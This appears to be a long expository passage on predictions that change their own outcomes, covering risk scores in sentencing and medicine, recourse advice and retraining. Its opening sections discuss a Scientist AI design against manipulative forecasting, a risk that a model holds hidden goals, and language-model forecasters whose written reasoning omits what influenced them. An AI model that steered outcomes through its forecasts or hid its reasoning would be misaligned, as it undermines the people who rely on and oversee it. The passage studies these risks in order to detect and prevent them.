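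Yoshua Bengio's proposed *Scientist AI* separates predicting from choosing. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which developers train a predictor on a fixed set of data and never reward it for the effects of its published predictions. They also must not choose between versions of the predictor by comparing their accuracy after release, which rules out the kind of selection described above. The predictor treats publication as an action, and must be able to estimate how likely an outcome would be if the system announced q. A separate program, which people can read and audit, looks for a value of q that would come true. If there are several, it chooses by explicit criteria such as safety, and if there are none, it can take the value that comes closest.

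Bengio and colleagues also prove that the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most R × C. Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the training target equally well, and C is how much training could raise that share. They argue that R is tiny for harms that would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards such errors. Both claims are plausible, but they come from reasoning about a design rather than measuring a trained system. The bound doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

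The design needs accurate predictions about the effects of announcements that nobody has made. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues call this an open problem. The bank has the same problem, because its records contain only one forecast per case and don't show what would have happened after a different one. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small, artificial cases in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. It is unknown whether a system could learn from these how a financial market or a frightened public would react.

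### Looking inside the forecaster

Researchers who know the response function can use a forecast to infer what a model is doing. In the readmission example, a model that ignored its influence and reported the rate without extra care would forecast 60%. One that aimed to be right after publication would forecast 40%, and one that aimed for the best score would forecast 42.5%. Outside a laboratory, nobody knows the response function that precisely, and a forecast of 42.5% could just as well be an unintentional error. Inspecting the model might then help by showing whether it represents the effect of its own forecast and how it uses that information.

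Finding such a representation would not prove manipulation, because an accurate forecast requires some estimate of how people will react to it. It would be suspicious if the model used that estimate to pick the more predictable outcome.

A model's written reasoning does not reliably show what influenced its forecast. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied language models trained to forecast news events from articles. The researchers removed an article from the prompt and compared the new forecast and reasoning with the old. In 23% of the cases where the article mattered a lot, the forecast changed but the reasoning did not reflect the change. When the researchers planted false evidence, the reasoning omitted its influence only 2.9% of the time.

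*Probes*, which are small classifiers trained to detect some fact from a network's internal activity, tracked changes in the forecasts better than the written reasoning did. Sarfati and colleagues found that changes in their probes' readings had a correlation of 0.57 with changes in the forecasts, compared with 0.22 for changes in the written reasoning. The probes also predicted the direction of the change in 84% of cases. This is good evidence that inspection can detect influences on a forecast that are missing from the model's written reasoning. But the influences tested were articles in the prompt, so these tests do not show whether a model takes account of its forecast's effect on readers.

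A natural next experiment would ask a model the same question twice, telling it once that nobody will see the forecast and once that a bank's depositors will. A probe might distinguish the two cases, but *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for inspecting language models, warns that a probe may find information the model never uses. Researchers would therefore also need to suppress or alter the representation the probe found and see whether the forecast changed, and in which direction.

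The Scientist AI's design would make some of this reasoning visible. One part of the system proposes explanations in ordinary language, the predictor assigns a probability to each statement, and those probabilities feed into the final answer. Fornasiere and colleagues expect this to make hidden goals harder to sustain. Bengio and colleagues concede that the network might still hold beliefs it cannot put into such statements, and that an unwanted goal could in principle operate there while the explanations remained coherent.

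## What explanations show, and what they change, when predictions have effects

Companies often explain a prediction with a *feature attribution*, which gives each input a number for how far it moved the prediction up or down. SHAP, a popular tool for this, takes the difference between one person's prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the inputs. In a model that simply adds up weighted inputs, each input's share is

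weight × (this person's value − the average value)

Suppose a software company's model adds 4 percentage points to a customer's predicted chance of renewing a subscription for each bug the customer has reported. The average customer has reported one bug. For a customer who has reported three, the two extra reports contribute 2 × 4 = 8 points to the prediction. A fourth report would raise the prediction by another 4 points, but it wouldn't necessarily make the customer more likely to renew.

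SHAP's documentation includes a warning about this, *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues. They trained a model to predict which of 10,000 simulated customers would renew. Because they had simulated the data, they knew the true effect of every input. The table compares the patterns SHAP found in the model with the effect of changing each input.

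| Input | Link with renewal in the model | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | Positive | None |
| Discount | Negative | Small and positive |
| Advertising aimed at the customer | Positive | None |
| Sales calls | Positive, but too weak | Positive |
| State of the regional economy | Positive | Positive, and about as strong as in the model |

Customers who need the product use it heavily, run into bugs, bother to report them, and renew. Salespeople offer the biggest discounts to customers who seem likely to leave. The company doesn't measure need, so the model picks up the effect of need through bug reports and discounts.

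SHAP described the model correctly in every row. A finance department forecasting revenue can use all of these correlations, because its forecast does not affect who renews. A sales team that used them to try to keep more customers would cut the discounts that help. Dillon and colleagues suggest that a request for more bugs would seem strange to the chief engineer. The advertising result is more likely to fool people, because it seems natural that advertising would increase renewals, and the company might discover the mistake only after spending the money.

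A method called *double machine learning* can correct the advertising result. It predicts both advertising and renewal from the other inputs, then checks whether customers who saw more advertising than predicted also renewed more often than predicted. In the simulation, there was no sign that they did (p = 0.85). The method works here because the company has recorded everything that influences both advertising and renewal. For discounts, it wrongly finds a large negative effect, because the company has not recorded need. To measure the effect of discounts, the company would have to vary them at random or find a case where they had varied almost by chance.

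The figure for sales calls is misleading for another reason. Sales calls lead to other interactions with the customer, which also encourage renewal, and the model attributes much of the calls' effect to those interactions. Removing interactions from the model corrects the figure for sales calls. But removing product usage, which influences both advertising and renewal, would make the advertising figure less accurate. An analyst has to know what causes what before deciding which inputs to keep, and cannot learn this from the attributions.

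### Sentencing scores

The sales team wants to know what would happen if it changed an input, while a judge with a risk score needs to know what would happen after each possible sentence. In *Making a Murderer* (2023), Khosrowi and van Basshuysen argue that US courts use reoffending risk scores without this knowledge. They call for *explainability-in-context*, which means understanding both how a tool computes its output and how its use affects the people and institutions around it.

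They illustrate the danger with an invented defendant, Terrell, who is 18 and has no criminal record when police arrest him for possessing methamphetamine with intent to distribute. Because a tool rates him high-risk, the judge rules out probation and sends him to prison for five years. A cellmate extorts money from him, he joins a gang for protection, and within six months of his release he kills a man for the gang. Anyone who checked the tool's predictions against later crimes would count this one as correct.

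For a high score to be self-fulfilling in this way, the score has to affect the sentence, and prison has to make reoffending more likely. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen's main evidence for the first condition is the case of Eric Loomis. Wisconsin accused him of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report included COMPAS scores that rated him high-risk on all three scales. It also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor cited them anyway. In ruling out probation, the judge mentioned the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized".

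Loomis challenged his sentence, partly because the company that makes COMPAS keeps its weights secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), noting that he could check the 21 questions and answers about his record that came with the scores. It held that judges could consider such scores alongside other factors, but could not treat them as decisive when judging whether someone could live safely in the community under supervision. It also required presentence reports to include warnings, for example that the weights are secret and that nobody had yet validated the tool on people in Wisconsin.

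The trial judge maintained that the sentence would have been the same without the scores. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen object that the judge should have considered whether it would have been the same with *different* scores. A judge who would imprison a defendant without any scores might grant probation if the defendant had three low scores.

Publishing the weights would have dealt with Loomis's complaint about secrecy. He could have seen how much each earlier arrest raised his score. But neither he nor the judge would have learned how prison would affect his chance of committing another crime.

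Loomis also objected that COMPAS takes gender into account. The court replied that doing so makes the scores more accurate, which also serves defendants' interests. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen describe an imaginary case in which this reply fails. Men and women start out equally likely to reoffend, but for decades judges believe that men are more dangerous and imprison more of them. If prison makes people more likely to reoffend, men will then commit more crimes, and a tool built from those records will be more accurate if it uses gender. Nobody has shown that the real difference between men and women arose this way, but the example shows that a variable can improve accuracy solely because of how judges have treated people.

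### Blue hair and a prediction for each sentence

To show how a developer might detect such a variable, Khosrowi and van Basshuysen compare blue hair with membership of a white supremacist terrorist organisation. Their two diagrams look roughly like this:

```
blue hair -----> prison -----> reoffending

prison <----- terrorist group -----> reoffending
                     :                    ^
                     :                    |
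              guns and contacts ----------+
```

The dotted line shows a correlation. Blue hair is linked to reoffending only because judges imprison people who have it. Members of the terrorist group reoffend because of their beliefs, their weapons and the people they know. In this example, prison is assumed to make no difference to them.

Here are invented figures for blue hair, in a place where judges imprison 80% of defendants with blue hair and 20% of the others:

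| | Reoffended after prison | Reoffended after probation | Reoffended overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue hair | 400 of 800 (50%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 460 of 1,000 (46%) |
| Other hair | 100 of 200 (50%) | 240 of 800 (30%) | 340 of 1,000 (34%) |

A tool that used hair colour would predict reoffending better than one that ignored it. But among people who got the same sentence, hair colour does not help predict reoffending, while membership of the terrorist group still would.

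Separating people by sentence can also create a false pattern. Suppose judges also imprison defendants who are hostile in court, hostile people reoffend more, and nobody records hostility. Prisoners without blue hair are then more likely to be hostile, because they were imprisoned for something other than their hair. Among prisoners, blue hair would be associated with less reoffending, even though it has no effect on reoffending. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen acknowledge that their check is crude and recommend more advanced causal methods. Those methods would still need a record of hostility, or some randomness in who goes to prison.

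They ultimately want a counterfactual prediction for every defendant, covering prison and at least one other sentence, such as probation. In the invented figures, a defendant with blue hair would get 50% for prison and 30% for probation, like everyone else, while a member of the terrorist group might get 70% for both. If the numbers differ, the judge can see that part of the risk would come from the sentence, and the defence lawyer can use this to argue for probation.

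In 2023, Khosrowi and van Basshuysen knew of no tool that did this. COMPAS drew heavily on an older reconviction score, whose developers had said that their method ignored any effect of the sentence on reconviction.

### Whether scores change sentences and prison raises reoffending

Virginia provides better evidence than the Loomis case that scores affect sentences. In the early 2000s, its courts began using risk scores to divert low-risk, nonviolent offenders from jail and prison. Defendants who scored below a cutoff got a recommendation for diversion. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it, who were otherwise very similar. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

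Judges still used their own discretion. Fewer than half of the defendants recommended for diversion got it, and judges were often lenient with young people, whose age raised their scores. The scores' effect may be larger in Virginia than in Wisconsin, because Virginia's scores came with a recommendation, whereas the report on Loomis advised against using his scores to decide on prison. Virginia imprisoned about as many nonviolent offenders as before, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. The version they published in 2024 also reports no detectable gain in public safety.

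The second step, from prison to reoffending, is much less certain. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen cite studies in which people who had been to prison reoffended more than similar people who had not. But judges try to imprison the most dangerous defendants, and the records may not include all their reasons.

Some courts assign cases to judges at random, which gets around this problem. Suppose harsh judges imprison 60% of defendants and lenient ones imprison 40%. Of the harsh judges' defendants, 44% reoffend, compared with 50% of the lenient judges'. Imprisoning 20 more people per 100 therefore prevented 6 of them from reoffending. So prison lowered the risk by 6/20, or 30 percentage points, for people whose sentence depended on which judge they got. The calculation assumes that harsh judges affect reoffending only by imprisoning more people, and not, for example, by imposing larger fines.

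Bhuller, Dahl and colleagues (2020), in *Incarceration, Recidivism, and Employment*, used this method in Norway. Prison reduced the probability of reoffending within five years by 29 percentage points, and the reduction continued after release. An ordinary regression on the same kind of records suggested that prison increased reoffending.

The contrast was even greater in a Finnish study of 44,611 people charged with financial crimes, described in *The effect of prison sentences on financial crime* (American Economic Association, 2026). A simple comparison suggested that prison raised reoffending by about 40 percentage points, but an analysis using the random assignment of judges showed that it lowered reoffending within three years by 43 points. That reduction is surprisingly large, since only about half of all such defendants reoffend within five years. Either the people whose sentence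 depended on the judge were much more likely than average to reoffend, or the estimate is too high.

Other studies that use random assignment of judges disagree. *Estimating effects of short-term imprisonment on crime using random judge assignments* (Wermink, Blokland and colleagues, 2024) found that in the Netherlands, a short prison term raised the share of people who reoffended by 10 percentage points compared with a sentence served outside prison. *Conviction, Incarceration, and Recidivism* found that in Virginia, prison reduced reoffending only for a short time, as one would expect if it prevented crime only while people were locked up. The same study found that a conviction without prison led to a large and lasting increase in reoffending compared with having the case dismissed. A defendant's predicted risk on probation therefore shouldn't be treated as the risk they would have had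 if the court had done nothing.

Stevenson and Doleac also used Virginia's score cutoffs to test the second step. For defendants near the cutoff, going to jail or prison reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. That period includes the time they spent locked up, so the overall reduction could hide some increase in reoffending after release. In studies of these kinds, prison after conviction most often has little measurable effect on reoffending, while detention before trial tends to increase it.

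Terrell's story is therefore possible but not typical, and Khosrowi and van Basshuysen offer it only as a proof of concept. Where prison lowers reoffending, as it seems to in Norway, a high score that leads to prison is self-defeating. Past prejudice would then make its victims look less likely to reoffend. If only 20% of people reoffended after prison in the blue-hair example, the overall reoffending rates would be 22% for people with blue hair and 28% for everyone else.

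This uncertainty strengthens the case for predicting a defendant's risk under each possible sentence, because prison may not change every defendant's risk in the same direction. In Norway, the whole reduction in reoffending came from people who had no job before prison. Among those who had been working, prison had no significant effect on reoffending, and many lost their jobs.

### Cost and feasibility

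If explainability-in-context is too expensive, companies may stop developing risk scores, and courts would lose whatever benefits the scores bring. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen respond that they are not asking for a moratorium. A judge who relies on a feeling that a defendant is dangerous may also bring about the crime by sending that person to prison, and it is harder to examine the judge's feeling than the formula behind a risk score.

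That is a good reason not to ban scores, but it doesn't settle what courts should do with the ones they have. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen also want developers to be accountable when tools that do not meet their standard cause harm. A company that took this seriously might well leave the market.

They regard predictions for each sentence as possible in principle, but few murderers get probation and few first-time shoplifters go to prison, so for many defendants at least one prediction would be an extrapolation. The estimates would be most reliable for defendants whom some judges imprison and others do not, which are also the cases where judges most need them.

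Some scores may do good by persuading a judge to keep a low-risk defendant out of a harmful prison. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen do not want to prevent this. Their standard requires people to understand a score's effects, but which effects are acceptable is a separate legal and ethical question. Better predictions would not settle that question. If prison would make a petty thief less likely to steal again, a judge might be tempted to impose a long sentence for a minor crime, but on some theories of punishment the sentence should depend only on what the defendant did, not on forecasts.

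### Advice to rejected applicants

People also act on explanations, so an explanation can be performative even if nobody changes the model. For example, a company that rejects a job applicant may explain what the applicant could change to be accepted next time. Researchers call this advice *recourse*. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) studies whether such advice still works after many people have followed it and the company has retrained its model.

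They use the example of a company that screens applicants for software engineering jobs. In its records, good engineers tend to have a master's degree or to be active on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The causes run as follows:

```
master's degree -----> skill -----> GitHub activity
```

The company might advise people to get a degree or to update their code on GitHub regularly. A degree teaches software engineering, but free tools can automate daily GitHub updates without making anyone a better programmer.

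Changing the prediction without changing the outcome is called *gaming*, and changing the outcome is called *improvement*. If a model predicts pupils' marks from the books in their homes, a family that buys books and leaves them unread is gaming it, while a pupil who reads more is improving. The same advice can lead to gaming or improvement. An applicant who responded to the GitHub advice by writing real programs every day would probably become a better engineer.

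Gaming can also harm people who never did it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants are active on GitHub, and 80% of those are qualified, compared with 20% of the other 800. The company invites a group to interviews only when at least half of its members are qualified, so it invites the active applicants. It then tells everybody else to be more active, and 300 of them, including 60 who are qualified, install a tool that generates activity automatically. The active group now has 500 people, of whom 220, or 44%, are qualified. The retrained model will reject them all, including the 160 qualified engineers the company used to invite.

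König and colleagues call advice *performatively valid* if retraining never turns an acceptance into a rejection, however much of the new data comes from people who followed the advice. They prove that advice is performatively valid if knowing what advice an applicant followed would not help the company predict whether the applicant is qualified, once it knows their current features. Automatic GitHub updates violate this condition because, among applicants with active accounts, those who were following advice are less likely to be qualified.

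Their main theorem assumes that no hidden factor influences more than one of the variables. Advice can then become invalid in only two ways:

- It tells people to change an effect of the outcome, such as GitHub activity.
- The decision to reject them, or the choice of advice, depended on an effect of the outcome.

The second is surprising because it means that even advice to get a degree can fail. In König and colleagues' example, whether people are qualified depends on their degree and their autonomy, and the company cannot observe autonomy. Among people without a degree, the most autonomous 45% are qualified, and only they are active on GitHub. Among people with a degree, the most autonomous 55% are qualified, and everybody is active on GitHub. The company accepts any group in which at least half are qualified, so it rejects only people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity, and tells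 them to get a degree.

Everyone the model rejects is among the least autonomous 55%. A degree qualifies only the most autonomous 10 of every 55, or about 18%. Suppose 1,000 applicants have both a degree and GitHub activity, and 200 of them got the degree because of the advice. About 36 of those 200 are qualified, as are 440 of the other 800, for a total of 476, or 47.6%. The retrained model therefore rejects all 1,000. The degree helped some of those who took the advice, but it also brought people into the group who were less autonomous than the graduates already there.

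Advice about causes remains valid under certain further conditions. One is that the unobserved influences change between applications, as when a patient in a closed psychiatric ward applies again for a day's leave and the weather and the examiner's questions are different. Another is that the new features contain as much information about the unobserved influences as the old ones did, which is true, for instance, if every variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise.

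### Three ways of choosing the advice

König and colleagues compare three methods, each of which looks for the cheapest change that meets its goal. A *counterfactual explanation* finds the smallest change to the applicant's features that would make the model accept them. *Causal recourse* looks for an action that would probably lead to acceptance, taking into account how changing one feature affects others. *Improvement-focused recourse* looks for an action that would probably make the applicant qualified. If x stands for the applicant's current features, a for the action and t for the required probability, the last two have these goals:

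- causal recourse: P(accepted | x, do(a)) ≥ t
- improvement-focused recourse: P(qualified | x, do(a)) ≥ t

When automatic GitHub updates take less effort than earning a degree, the first two methods may recommend the updates. Improvement-focused recourse will not, because the updates do not make anyone qualified.

The researchers tested the methods on five kinds of artificial data and on real data about college students, where the task was to predict first-year grades. Each test had one feature that caused the outcome and one that was an effect of it. The researchers made the effect easier to change, so counterfactual explanations and causal recourse always targeted the effect, while improvement-focused recourse targeted the cause.

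They then simulated people following the advice and checked whether the same features still indicated a good outcome. With counterfactual explanations and causal recourse, the probability of a good outcome for people with given features fell in every artificial setting, by 70% to 100% in one of them. With improvement-focused recourse, it stayed the same in all but one setting, where it rose, which does applicants no harm.

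Finally, they retrained the models on data in which a third of the cases came from people who had followed the advice. In the college setting, the acceptance rate among those people dropped by nearly 80% under counterfactual explanations and causal recourse. Under improvement-focused recourse, acceptance rates did not change in any setting.

The researchers chose how hard each feature was to change, so the results show how badly advice can fail when it targets effects, but not how often the common methods give such advice. The students' data were real, but the researchers assumed what caused what and simulated the students' responses. Even so, the theorem explains why the advice failed, and the same thing should happen wherever people can easily change a feature that doesn't affect the outcome.

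König and colleagues recommend that organisations give applicants only advice that can make them more qualified. To do this, an organisation must know which features cause applicants to be qualified, and the screening model's weights would not show that.

### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

Explanations also affect how much people rely on a prediction. In medicine, this can change a patient's treatment, so it matters whether explanations help doctors reject bad advice or just make them more confident in all advice.

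*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan et al., 2018) reports randomised experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants saw models that made identical predictions but differed in how many inputs they used and whether their workings were visible. People who saw a transparent model with few inputs were better at working out what it would predict, but no better at following it when that was to their advantage. When the model made a sizable mistake, people who could see how it worked were worse at noticing and correcting it, apparently because they had too much information.

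The predictions were identical and the researchers assigned the models at random, so this is strong evidence that transparency itself caused the difference. It is weaker evidence about experts, who may know which details to look at.

The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first without AI, then with an AI prediction, and then with an added map of the parts of the image that had most influenced the prediction. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the prediction, and 88.5% with the map added, but the improvement from the map was not statistically significant. Because the surgeons went through the conditions in sequence, practice may also have contributed to the gains. The review also covers an experiment in which 118 people saw one of three kinds of explanation.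 One kind did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but people can trust an explanation more without getting better at spotting errors.

Some trials have had better results. The study *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found the improvement in its title, but it included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. In such a test, anything that persuades people to follow the advice will raise accuracy. Suppose doctors without explanations accept 95% of correct advice and overrule half of the wrong advice. With explanations, they accept all of the correct advice but overrule only 20% of the wrong advice. Their accuracy then depends on how good the model is:

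| Share of the model's advice that is correct | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 100% |
| 90% | 90.5% | 92% |
| 70% | 81.5% | 76% |

In this example, the explanations help while the model is good and do harm once it gets worse. A hospital that tested them only on correct advice would have no warning of the harm.

These experiments are consistent with the pneumonia case, in which researchers found the asthma problem because the model was readable. They were examining the whole model and could compare each part with medical knowledge, while a doctor with a patient waiting has one prediction to judge and little time. A hospital may therefore benefit from having experts study a readable model before doctors use it, even if showing its workings to every doctor doesn't help further.

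### What a readable model can answer

For a sentencing score like the one in the Loomis case, a readable model could answer only some of the questions that a defendant or a judge might ask:

| Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Are the defendant's details correct? | Check the inputs against the criminal record |
| How much did earlier arrests raise the score? | Read the model |
| What would the score be with two fewer arrests? | Run the model again |
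| Would a lower score have led to a different sentence? | Compare defendants just above and just below a cutoff, or vary at random which scores judges see |
| Would the defendant be less likely to reoffend on probation? | Compare sentences that differ partly by chance, as when courts assign judges at random |
| Would a training course reduce reoffending, or only the score? | Run an experiment, or draw on existing evidence about what causes reoffending |
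| Would seeing the weights help judges catch errors? | Test judges on cases that include wrong scores |

The last four answers depend on how people behave, so they can't be learned from the formula alone, however detailed the explanation. But reading the model can help people decide which of these questions to investigate. If Loomis's lawyers had been able to see a large weight on gender, they could have asked whether Wisconsin's judges had been sending men to prison for crimes that got women probation.

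## Checking a model once it is in use

A model that passed its tests last year may perform worse now. If its predictions are non-performative, we can find out by continuing to compare them with outcomes. A weather service can score each month's forecasts against that month's weather. If the scores get worse, the cause may be the model, the measurements or a changing climate, but not people's responses to the forecasts.

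Medical models also become outdated. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every model has an expiry date, usually unstated, because patients, treatments and measurement methods change. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a study that followed four machine-learning models over two and a half years and 1.83 million records. Their accuracy declined gradually as the patient population changed.

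A performative model can also become less accurate because it works, as when doctors prevent some of the deaths it predicted, and it can become more accurate by doing harm.

### Better accuracy from worse care

Researchers often judge medical risk models by their AUC ("area under the curve"), the measure that Caruana and colleagues reported for their pneumonia models. AUC depends only on how often a model ranks someone who had the outcome above someone who did not, counting ties as half, so halving every prediction would not change it.

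For each threshold for calling a patient high-risk, the curve in the name plots *sensitivity*, the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags, against the share of people without the outcome whom it flags. *Specificity* is the share of people without the outcome whom it does not flag.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying patients because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and reserves radiotherapy for patients with the best predicted survival. People with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But these were the patients it was helping, because fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation.

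In an invented example with 2,000 patients, the model predicts 60% survival for slow tumours and 40% for fast ones, which were the true rates when everybody got radiotherapy. Without radiotherapy, survival is still 60% for slow tumours but only 20% for fast ones.

| | Alive at six months, everyone treated | Alive at six months, only slow tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 600 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 |
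| Fast-growing tumour | 400 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |
| All patients | 1,000 of 2,000 | 800 of 2,000 |
| Model's AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

When a model sorts patients into two groups, its AUC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, as van Amsterdam and colleagues show in an appendix. Here those are the share of survivors who had slow tumours and the share of the dead who had fast ones. Under the old policy both were 60%, so the AUC was 0.60. Under the new policy they are 600 of 800 (75%) and 800 of 1,200 (67%), so the AUC is 0.71.

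Survival in the fast group has halved, and the model separates survivors from non-survivors better than before. Its Brier score has also improved, from 0.24 to 0.22, because deaths in the fast group have become easier to predict.

The example is hypothetical, but doctors do use predictions this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from aggressive treatment. Whether withholding treatment harms these patients depends on how much it would have helped them, which the score's accuracy does not measure.

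Withholding treatment also removes the evidence that could correct the policy. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a rule for ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Hospitals following the rule do not offer ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If the rule excludes people who have had stem-cell transplants, their survival may fall further. ECMO may later improve enough to save many of them, but the hospitals will not notice, because none of these patients gets it.

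Learning can stop even when the prediction doesn't change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. If doctors withdraw treatment because a patient is predicted to die, the patient dies whether or not treatment could have saved them, so the records look the same in both cases.

### When a rising AUC is bad news

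Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors act on it, a narrower definition than the usual one. They call a model harmful if some group of patients does worse than under the old policy. This happens when doctors using the model stop treating a group that benefited from treatment, or start treating a group that treatment hurts.

A model can provably be both self-fulfilling and harmful. If doctors treat only patients with a good predicted outcome, and the treatment never makes any group worse, the model is always self-fulfilling. If doctors previously treated everyone, the model is also harmful whenever the group that loses treatment had been benefiting from it. By contrast, if doctors treat the patients at highest risk and the treatment lowers everyone's risk, the AUC always falls.

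Their proof covers eight cases, which fit into four rows:

| Treated before the model | Treated with the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

In each row, treatment changes for only one group. The AUC rises if the two groups' outcomes move apart and falls if they move closer together. In the first row, treatment changes for patients with a poor outlook, so a rising AUC means they are doing even worse. In the second, it changes for patients with a good outlook, so a rising AUC means they are doing even better.

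The last row covers a common use of risk scores. Suppose 1,000 people have a 30% risk of a heart attack, another 1,000 have a 10% risk, and nobody is taking preventive medicine. A clinic then starts giving the medicine to the high-risk group, whose risk falls to 12%. Heart attacks drop from 400 to 220, and the model's AUC drops from 0.66 to 0.53, barely better than guessing. If the clinic withdrew the model for poor accuracy and stopped the medicine too, there would be 180 more heart attacks.

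A low AUC in a hospital that already uses a model is therefore hard to interpret. The model may not work there, or doctors may have been acting on its warnings and preventing what it predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues raise this problem about a 2021 study by Wong and colleagues, which tested a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

The table assumes that there are only two groups of patients, that doctors previously treated either everybody or nobody, and that the mix of patients stays the same. If doctors had been treating some patients in each group, the model could change the treatment of both groups, and a rising AUC could mean either harm or benefit. A change in the mix can also change the AUC by itself. If 90% of the cancer centre's patients had slow tumours instead of half, the AUC under the old policy would be 0.54 instead of 0.60,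 with no change in anyone's chances.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues tested whether the problem needs unusual conditions by calculating the AUC before and after deployment for many combinations of risks and treatment effects, including treatments that help one group and hurt the other. Harmful self-fulfilling models appeared without extreme treatment effects, and in some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. This makes the danger credible in ordinary medicine, but does not show how many real models are harmful. They left to later work models with continuous features and past policies that varied between patients. They suggest using the table to work out afterwards whether a model did harm, but do not recommend it as a routine test.

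### A model that stays calibrated

Calibration would have exposed the problem at the cancer centre. The model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast tumours, and only 20% survived.

Suppose a model was calibrated on the old records, and doctors then use it to choose treatments. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that it stays calibrated only if, in each group, either the treatment stayed the same or the change in treatment did not affect the outcome. Using a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has therefore not changed the outcome in any group.

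The reason is simple. Let π be 1 if a group gets treatment and 0 if it does not. Then, for each group,

new outcome rate − old outcome rate = (new π − old π) × (rate with treatment − rate without)

A model calibrated on the old records predicts the old rate. It is also calibrated on the new records only if the rate is the same, which requires one of the two factors on the right to be zero. Neither factor is zero for fast tumours. The new π minus the old is −1, and radiotherapy raises survival by 20 percentage points, so survival falls by 20 points.

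We can therefore infer the model's effect from the size and direction of the error, provided nothing else has changed. But if a new drug for fast-growing tumours had arrived in the same year and raised survival without radiotherapy from 20% to 40%, the model would have looked perfectly calibrated, and nobody would have known that some of those patients might have lived longer with both treatments.

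The theorem applies to models that predict outcomes under the old policy. The self-consistent readmission forecast of 40% does not contradict it, because the old rate was 60% and the forecast became right only after staff responded to it. With more than two groups, calibration can also stay the same because effects cancel out. For example, if a treatment helps half of the patients with the same predicted risk and hurts the other half equally, their average outcome does not change.

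The owner of a miscalibrated model may be tempted to retrain it. If the cancer centre retrained its model on the new records, the model would predict 20% survival for fast tumours and 60% for slow ones. It would then be perfectly calibrated, with an AUC of 0.71, and would stay that way as long as the centre kept withholding radiotherapy from the wrong patients.

### Retraining on affected data

When outcomes turn out better than a model predicted, doctors may have acted on the predictions, or the underlying risk may have fallen for other reasons. Retraining can be dangerous in the first case but is right in the second. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, point out that routine retraining treats every error as the second kind.

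One of their examples is a score for the risk of an emergency hospital admission. The first version shows that a certain drug raises the risk, so doctors take patients off it. The second version learns from records that list the patients' drugs at the start of the year and their admissions by the end. Many patients listed as taking the drug had stopped in time to avoid admission, so the second version underestimates the drug's danger. If the hospital switches to the second version, doctors may leave patients on the drug. Similarly, a successful flu vaccination campaign lowers the number of cases, and someone reading the new figures naively would conclude that people no longer need the vaccine.

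Let X be what the hospital knows about a patient at the start, Y the outcome and ρ₀ the first score. The first score estimates E[Y | X], the average outcome for patients like this one when there is no score. The second estimates

E[Y | X, do(ρ₀)]

This is the average outcome when doctors see the first score, so it stops being the right number as soon as the hospital withdraws that score. Lenert and colleagues warned of this problem in a 2019 article, "Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…", and Liley and colleagues develop the idea mathematically. If the hospital keeps retraining the model, the scores may settle down or alternate between two values, as with the infection forecasts described earlier.

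Liley and colleagues also prove that a better method of fitting the model can lead to worse measured performance. Suppose the clinic with the heart medicine prescribes it only above a predicted risk of 25%, and its first model is so crude that it gives everybody a 20% risk. Nobody gets the medicine, and the model's total of 400 predicted heart attacks is exactly right. A better model identifies the 30% and 10% groups. It also predicts 400 heart attacks, but the high-risk group now gets the medicine and only 220 occur. A manager who compared the predicted and actual totals might go back to the crude model.

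Retraining data can also have gaps. Fybish and Susnjak note that when a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan, its later records cover only the people it approved. If the model wrongly rejects everyone in some group, no member of that group gets a chance to repay, so retraining on those records cannot correct the mistake.

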